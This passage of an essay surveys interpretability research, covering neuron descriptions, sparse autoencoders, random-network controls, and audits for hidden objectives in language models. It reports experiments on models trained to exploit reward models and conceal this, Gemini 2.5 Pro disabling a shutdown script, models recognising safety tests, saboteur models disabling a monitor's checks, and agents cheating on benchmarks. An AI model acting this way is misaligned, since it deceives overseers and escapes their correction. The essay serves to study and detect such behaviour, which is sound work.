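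People therefore add little if the job is to summarise a neuron's strongest examples. But neither side could run new experiments, which is how people had tested their account of the curve detectors. An agent called MAIA can run such experiments on image models by generating and editing pictures to see how a neuron responds. Atkinson and Feucht report that on artificial neurons whose function was known in advance, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to descriptions written by people with the same tools.

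All these descriptions cover what activates a neuron, and most leave out what the neuron does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which might make the next word start with a capital letter or help the model count sentences. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Choi and colleagues' description doesn't mention John. Cammarata describes a similar mistake about a neuron for the *Titanic*, which seemed to do several unrelated things. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come, but the tool had examined only the words before.

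### High scores and wrong descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran two tests on 300 of OpenAI's descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. First, they wrote sentences containing things that fit each description and checked whether its neuron was active. Second, they searched a large body of text for things that activate the neuron and checked whether these fit the description.

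The neurons were active in only 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they should be. The descriptions also covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the researchers' test sentences. Another, described as responding to four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

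These descriptions had scored well because of how the test passages were chosen. For each neuron, the score used five passages with high activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The five high-activation passages all contain "2000", so the description fits them. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will contain it and reveal the mistake.

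The original scores also didn't predict which of the 300 descriptions would do well in the new tests (the correlation was −0.1). But all 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, so a description that scored 0.9 could still be better than one that scored 0.1. Descriptions paired with random neurons failed completely, so those paired with their own neurons did contain some information.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons in the way the descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, patching in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, patching the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept worked about as well as patching random neurons. Choosing neurons by their activations instead worked much better. Even then, the researchers had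 to patch hundreds of neurons, and they found no task in which patching a single neuron had the right effect.

Part of the problem is that ordinary language is vague. A description like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which makes them hard to refute. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better. The descriptions would be more exact, but fewer people could read them.

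### Sparse autoencoders

The poor results might also mean that neurons are the wrong things to describe. Bills and colleagues started with a random direction across the neurons of one layer, described it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated these steps. The directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. The comparison favors the directions, because the procedure adjusted them to raise the score.

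Sparse autoencoders look for directions without using descriptions. Researchers at Anthropic argued for them in 2023 in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. If superposition is real, only a few of a layer's many features are active at once. A program might then recover the features by finding a large dictionary of directions that lets it rebuild each set of activations from only a few entries.

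Let x be the list of activations in a layer. The autoencoder first calculates a strength f for each feature, then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d in proportion to their strengths:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the weights W, the directions d and the constants b and c to minimise a loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the size of the penalty. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the program could avoid the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

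The earlier example with two neurons, P and Q, shows how this works. A dog activates P, a cat activates Q and a car activates both. Suppose that the dictionary contains a direction for each animal and one for the car, and that λ is 0.2. When both neurons have an activation of 1, there are several ways to rebuild the activations:

| Features used | Strengths | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
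| Dog and cat | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Car | 1.41 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Car, slightly weaker | 1.31 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The car takes one feature to describe and the two animals take two, so an autoencoder would use the car feature even if the picture showed a dog and a cat and no later part of the network responded to cars. The loss measures how concisely the autoencoder describes the activations, and the most concise description may not match how the network uses them.

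The last row has the lowest loss even though it doesn't rebuild the activations exactly. So minimizing this loss leaves some error even when the dictionary is perfect. Researchers have tried other penalties to reduce this error.

A trained autoencoder produces unlabelled directions, so researchers again ask a language model to describe them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for doing this and five scoring methods that need less compute than the original one. In one of them, *detection*, a language model gets a description and a mixture of passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature, whether weakly or strongly. The research group EleutherAI prefers this approach partly because the original score can be high even when a description is too broad. For instance, a feature might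 respond to "stop" only in some contexts, but predicting activation on every "stop" could still give a high correlation.

### What the dictionary leaves out

We can measure an autoencoder's residual by putting the rebuilt activations back into the language model and seeing how much worse it predicts text. In 2024, Bushnaq estimated that doing this at one layer usually makes a model perform like one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute, or less. Studying circuits of features requires replacing activations at several layers at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

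Published figures often looked much better than this. Researchers commonly reported how much of a model's performance an autoencoder recovers, relative to setting the layer's activations to zero. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 3, rises to 10 when the activations are set to zero, and is 3.35 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder then recovers 95% of the performance. But setting a layer to zero ruins the model, so almost any replacement looks good in comparison. Each further reduction in error also takes more compute than the last, so a model with an error of 3.35 might have needed far less training than one with an error of 3.

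Leo Gao, who has also worked on sparse autoencoders, agreed that such percentages are misleadingly high. Gao added that reconstruction is only one measure of quality, and that whether people can explain when each feature is active also matters. Neel Nanda agreed too, but said that errors are hard to convert into compute, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful tools.

Some researchers use the term *dark matter* for what the autoencoder fails to rebuild. In 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear formula could predict about half of this error from the original activations. Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same text as smaller ones, whereas a larger dictionary should gradually remove the error if it came only from rare features that didn't fit into a smaller one. The part of the error that the formula couldn't predict seemed to contain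 fewer undiscovered features, so some of what the network represents may not take the form of a sum of directions.

Nobody knows whether a person could read that part. A description of a feature, however accurate, covers only what the autoencoder has already found.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then made them a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why. The team had reduced the reconstruction error but couldn't tell how useful that was, and saw no sign that the error would ever disappear.

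The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier using a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget selected knowledge.

Sparse autoencoders also disappointed in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in these tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because it had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations for this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The team found the best direction by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one.

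Google DeepMind's team now advises researchers to pick a task that would show real progress and to try the simplest methods first. In one of the team's studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutting down took priority over its other work, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine any activations.

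The team still considers autoencoders a powerful way to find things that nobody was looking for. For example, autoencoders revealed features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place. But the team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study should collect examples of it instead. Microscope AI depends on unexpected discoveries, for which autoencoders still look useful, so these negative results are weaker evidence against it than against using autoencoders to control a model.

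Other researchers defended the older aim of understanding networks in full, as Chris Potts, one of Huang's co-authors, had already done in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, so AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists. But he admitted that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, OpenAI discovered and fixed the problem without known help from research on circuits.

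In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) also criticises keeping the tools of interpretability while judging them by their results on a chosen task.

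Google DeepMind's position is less strict than the comparison with Newton implies. Researchers can follow their curiosity and choose a test afterwards, and a successful prediction about the model's behaviour counts as passing, so Newton's mechanics would have passed easily. A more serious disagreement is about time. The team aims to drop a line of research if it shows no promise within about two weeks. Lindsey, whose work the team admires, also finds such tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way.

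### Testing the method on a random network

A description can score well even if it has nothing to do with what the network learned. Researchers can check for this by applying the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the descriptions of that network score equally well, high scores are not evidence of learning.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some kinds of map hardly changed. These maps had mostly traced the edges of objects, which are in the image regardless of how the classifier was trained. People had found them convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to label an image "bird". Other kinds of map did change, so the test separated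 better methods from worse ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and used a standard analysis to look for responses. They found apparent responses because they had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 100,000 regions and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, we should expect about 100 false alarms. Someone who searches hundreds of thousands of neurons for striking examples faces a similar risk.

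Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights, then had a language model describe the features. In many cases, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The reconstruction errors were often similar.

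A transformer with random weights still begins by giving each word its own list of numbers. Later layers scramble these lists but usually keep different words apart, so an autoencoder may well find a direction for "Wednesday". A language model will describe this direction as "the word Wednesday" and get a score close to 1. The description is correct, but it shows only that the text contained the word.

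So a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. This also weakens the comparison between Choi's machine and the human expert, because both were optimizing the same kind of score.

But two sets of features can have the same average score and still represent different things, so the result doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. In the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, for example, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and replacing those features changed the model's answer. There is no reason to expect a random network to connect Dallas with Texas, and it wouldn't answer correctly in the first place.

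Experiments on the network therefore provide better evidence than descriptions of what activates it. These experiments need the same control, though, because Méloux and colleagues note that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. The automatic scores revealed none of these problems, which people discovered by asking what else could have produced a good score.

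### Agents that describe neurons

By 2026, some researchers had given up dictionaries and trained language models to describe activations directly in words (for example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Goodfire went back to neurons. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project in 2023, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary work on Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main function. The model, the tools and the definition of success had all changed since 2023, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase.

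In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published a more detailed study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They judged each neuron by its role in circuits, whether or not the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

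| Test | What a model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each word, to stand in for the ablated neuron | Repairs 73% of the damage that can be repaired |
| Input synthesis | Writes text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

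The detection result is the least informative, for the reason Huang and colleagues gave. Suppose an agent describes the imaginary Wednesday neuron as responding to days of the week. A judge using that description would accept every passage with "Wednesday" and reject nearly all random text, so the description would score very well. A better test would include passages about Thursday, which the judge would wrongly accept.

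Simulation is closer to the stricter score that Bills and colleagues could rarely use, because it measures how the predictions affect the model. The 73% applies only to strong activations, which the researchers argue are the ones that matter. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised parts, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai points out that they tested this on a single model and left one of its always-active parts untouched. Under the same error limit, models in the Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's model. Weak activations may therefore matter more in other models.

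Input synthesis tests a description on inputs outside the data, which OpenAI's 2023 method did not do. An agent that had only noticed a coincidence in the examples probably could not write text that activates the neuron more strongly than any of them.

Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions across the neurons of the trained model. This helps to show whether neurons are better units than an arbitrary mixture. Heap's control tests whether the method would give similar results if the model had learned nothing. The comparison with random directions can't test this, because a random direction in a trained model still carries a good deal of what the model learned.

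The three tests differ in how well they distinguish a trained network from a random one. A random network could probably do well on detection, since many of its neurons may respond to particular words. It might also do well on input synthesis, if an agent found an unusual combination of those words. Doing well on simulation would be harder. If damage means worse predictions of real text, removing a neuron from a random network does hardly any, because the network already couldn't predict the text.

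Practical tests provide some further evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons chosen partly by their automatic descriptions to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Keyword search is a useful comparison because a neuron that responded only to particular words shouldn't do much better. The neurons were also about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

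Goodfire could answer Heap and colleagues directly by giving its agents a copy of the model with random weights, without telling them the weights were random, and scoring the descriptions in the same way. If the agents wrote equally confident descriptions and these passed the detection test, researchers would know to disregard that score. The experiment would also show whether any agent noticed that the network had learned nothing.

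## Audits for a hidden objective

In an *auditing game*, researchers hide something specific in a network and ask others to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score people and automated tools against it.

Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views described an early version of this kind of audit. One researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out what changed without looking at the pictures it gets wrong. This rule makes the exercise a test of interpretability, because anyone who saw a few mislabelled pictures could guess the change without examining the network. Olah's team wanted tools that would find such problems reliably instead of by luck.

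### A model that exploits its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game with looser rules, using a language model. The model had learned to exploit *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training. If a reward model scores some kinds of answers too highly, a chatbot can raise its score by giving those kinds of answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version of this model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe the training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as liking recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

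Someone who chats with the model may well notice odd habits, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. To succeed, the auditor must also discover what connects these habits: the model has learned that they exploit errors in reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

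Auditors could find evidence in several places. They can see the model's habits by talking to it. The training data contains the Oxford documents, which almost state the answer. Inside the model, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle layer, often active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. To learn how much each source matters, researchers have to repeat the audit without some of the sources, which is much easier with agents than with people.

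### Agents play the same game

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the game to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model.

The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%. Much of this gain may come from more tries. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of four independent runs will succeed 43% of the time.

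The human teams did better than the agent, but the comparison is rough. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, which may have inflated its score. On the other hand, the agent sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

Bricken and colleagues found that both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning, but the two overlapped. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may have worked partly as a complicated way of searching those documents. If so, its success is weaker evidence of what we can learn from a network's internals alone.

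### Fifty-six models with secrets

A tool that works on one model may not work on another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model had stronger training against revealing the behaviour.

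An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Several tools changed how the model produced text. *Prefilling* makes the model start its answer with words the agent chooses, *user sampling* makes it write the user's next message, and *text completion* makes it continue ordinary text outside the chat format.

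| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without help | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

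None of the best tools looks inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and then given the weaker training against disclosure. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on models given the stronger training.

Access to the model's internals did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found features for AI governance, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it discovered the behaviour in 8 runs. But prefilling with varied prompts succeeded in 15 runs, so access to the internals wasn't necessary.

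Sheshadri and colleagues also found a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without help, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

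The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. An autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and did not test for this kind of cheating. It could easily have done so if it had thought of the hypothesis. A person or a stronger agent might have made the connection, though no people took part in this experiment.

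### Turning activations into text

As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* notes, trained researchers still have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a method that produces ordinary text instead. It uses two language models, which start as copies of the model under study (the second with its later layers removed):

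1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation, here the whole list of numbers at one layer and position, and writes a description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. A program measures the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

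The researchers compared the error with the error from always guessing the average activation, much as OpenAI's stricter score for neuron descriptions did. By this measure, the text accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Lipton had worried about systems trained to produce explanations that people find convincing. This training doesn't depend on whether people like the text, but it doesn't require the text to be readable or true either. The two models could have developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages that produced the activations. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers later paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most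 of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### A second audit of the same model

The researchers then returned to the model with the hidden objective, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked knowledge of the original game. With the new tool, the agent could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of the activations and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general data had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help.

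When the agent could search only the early training data, it searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. In that setting, the text descriptions added nothing. The agent did worse when it could search all the training data, because it assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

The agent also benefited from what people already knew. The researchers applied the tool at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also found that the old scoring rules undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they extended the rules to give credit for it.

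We also don't know where the verbaliser gets its information. Because it starts as a copy of the audited model, its weights already contain information about the Oxford study, and it might mention the study even if the activation doesn't represent it. This hardly matters for the audit, since the information comes from the audited model either way, but it does matter if we want to know what the model was computing when it added the chocolate. We could test this by giving activations from an ordinary model to the same verbaliser and seeing whether it still mentions the study.

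### What the text suggested about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Because the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, the researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

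In another test, the researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question, and that they outweighed the tool's result.

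Researchers can also use descriptions in experiments. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Opus 4.6. They edited a description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

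The method may also reveal when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning in one transcript didn't question the scenario. But a description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers looked for such signs at 50 sampled positions in each conversation. For 10 of 16 tests, they found signs in more than 5% of conversations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. As a control, they checked 50 real coding sessions and found signs in two, both about designing tests.

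Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changes when it should. It fell or stayed the same when they made the tests more realistic. It rose when they altered the activations to make the model more likely to treat the situation as a test, and fell when they altered them to make this less likely.

### How the text can be wrong

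The descriptions often include false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

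These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about a passage with the passage, but a claim about what the model is planning can't be checked this way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. It may also miss information that is hard to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

For these reasons, the researchers treat the text as a source of hypotheses and test them in other ways. The verbaliser automates much of the reading of activations, but in the case of the Russian replies, it was people who thought of the translation error and looked for it in the data. An agent could probably do this too if it were given the data and told that the replies were a problem.

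### A person reads the transcripts

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested what a person adds to an automated audit. The researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. When one of these three had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it disabled the monitor's checks instead. The training did not teach the models to hide such behaviour from auditors.

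An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, then produced scores and a summary report. Bowman, who knew only that some of the models might be saboteurs, had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly. The agent's overall scores and report revealed only one saboteur.

The agent had found evidence against the other two and almost always flagged it in its notes on individual conversations. But it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations. For example, if 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08. Bowman caught the other saboteurs by reading the conversations that scored highest, including those that scored highest for bizarre behaviour.

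So the audit needed a person, but perhaps only because of how the agent summarised its results. A program could easily select the highest-scoring conversations and give them to another agent to read. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared them with the released version of Sonnet 4.5. The audit relied on the models' behaviour, so it isn't evidence about whether people are better at interpreting internals.

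### Finding fixes and judging ideas

Later in 2026, Anthropic published two studies that compared AI and human judgement in safety research more generally. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten measurable problems in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on several benchmarks and building on one another's results. The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap to a perfect score.

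For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety worked for up to eight hours and submitted ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

The scoring was hard on first attempts, because a method that failed to improve even one benchmark got zero. Unlike the researchers, the agents could learn from such failures and try again. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 methods per problem. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers.

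They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, which the agents could test and improve. These runs did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is better evidence that the agents didn't need the researchers' suggestions, although the agents in both sets of runs had read published human methods. People had also chosen the problems and checked the benchmarks by hand. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts, most often resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

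Most research ideas don't come with a benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

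In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that choice 77% of the time. The models' answers sometimes changed with the order of the proposals. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

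The 77% applies only to pairs with a clear preference. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether they are right. A commenter on the *TASTE* post estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model used little computation and couldn't search the web.

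The results of the two studies are compatible. With a benchmark, an agent can try 150 methods and keep the best, even if it is bad at judging them. It can't do this without a score to compare them by. Auditing a new model is closer to having no score, because nobody knows in advance what is hidden in the model or whether anything is.

People might supply the missing judgement, but only if they can follow what the agents did. At Arcadia Impact, a single run of automated alignment research produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that researchers who read the logs often formed false impressions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive them.

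## A theorem about knots

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to learn about mathematics, whereas auditors examine a model to learn about the model itself. The team, from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, trained a network to predict a property of knots and examined which inputs it relied on. This led the mathematicians to a new theorem, which they proved. The proof settles whether the theorem is true, so critics have argued about how much the network contributed.

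### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if someone could move and stretch one into the other without cutting the string. It can be hard to tell from drawings whether two knots are the same, so mathematicians calculate *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however the string lies. If an invariant has different values for two drawings, they show different knots.

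The *signature* is an algebraic invariant. To calculate it, mathematicians take a surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a loop of wire, and make a table of how loops on the surface wind around one another. The table defines a quantity that is positive in some directions and negative in others. The signature is usually the number of positive directions minus the number of negative ones, and for a knot it is always even. The signature limits how simple a surface bounded by the knot can be in four-dimensional space. If the signature is −8, for example, an ordinary two-sided surface needs at least four holes.

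*Hyperbolic invariants* come from the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a curved geometry called hyperbolic. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so any length or volume measured in it is also an invariant. Some of these measurements describe a tube around the knot. The tube's surface is flat in this geometry, and cutting it open gives a parallelogram. One side, the *longitude*, runs once along the knot, and the other, the *meridian*, runs once around it. If we lay the longitude along a horizontal axis, three numbers describe the parallelogram: the length λ of the longitude, and the distances a and b that the meridian goes sideways and up.

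The signature and the hyperbolic invariants belong to different branches of mathematics, and nobody had known of a connection between them.

### From a prediction to a proof

The mathematicians suspected a connection. They chose the signature as the target because it is a whole number and easy to calculate, then used existing software to calculate invariants for about 2.7 million knots. A network with three layers of 300 neurons predicted the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for chance, and never wrong by more than 2.

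Davies and colleagues used an attribution method to find out which inputs mattered. For each input, they calculated how strongly the network's error responded to a small change in that input, and averaged the result over many knots. The inputs λ, a and b stood out. Attribution scores can mislead, so they trained another network on these three inputs alone, and it did as well as the original.

The scores gave the mathematicians three inputs but no formula. According to DeepMind (2021), the attribution results guided Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, to a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

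slope = λa / (a² + b²)

If you start on the meridian and walk along the tube at right angles to it until you reach the meridian again, you will have gone once along the knot, but you may also have drifted around the tube. The slope is this drift, measured in lengths of the meridian. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, a is zero and so is the slope.

The mathematicians' companion paper, by Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, gives the measurements for two knots:

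| Knot | λ | a | b | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.928 | 0.724 | 1.016 | 1.827 | 0.913 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.723 | −1.284 | 0.515 | −18.606 | −9.303 | −8 |

The signature is roughly half the slope. When the researchers fitted a linear model to the slope alone, it also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope seems to capture everything the network had learned from the geometry. They conjectured that for every hyperbolic knot K,

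|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. Several large datasets supported this conjecture, but the researchers then tried to disprove it by generating about 36,000 knots of a special kind, and found counterexamples.

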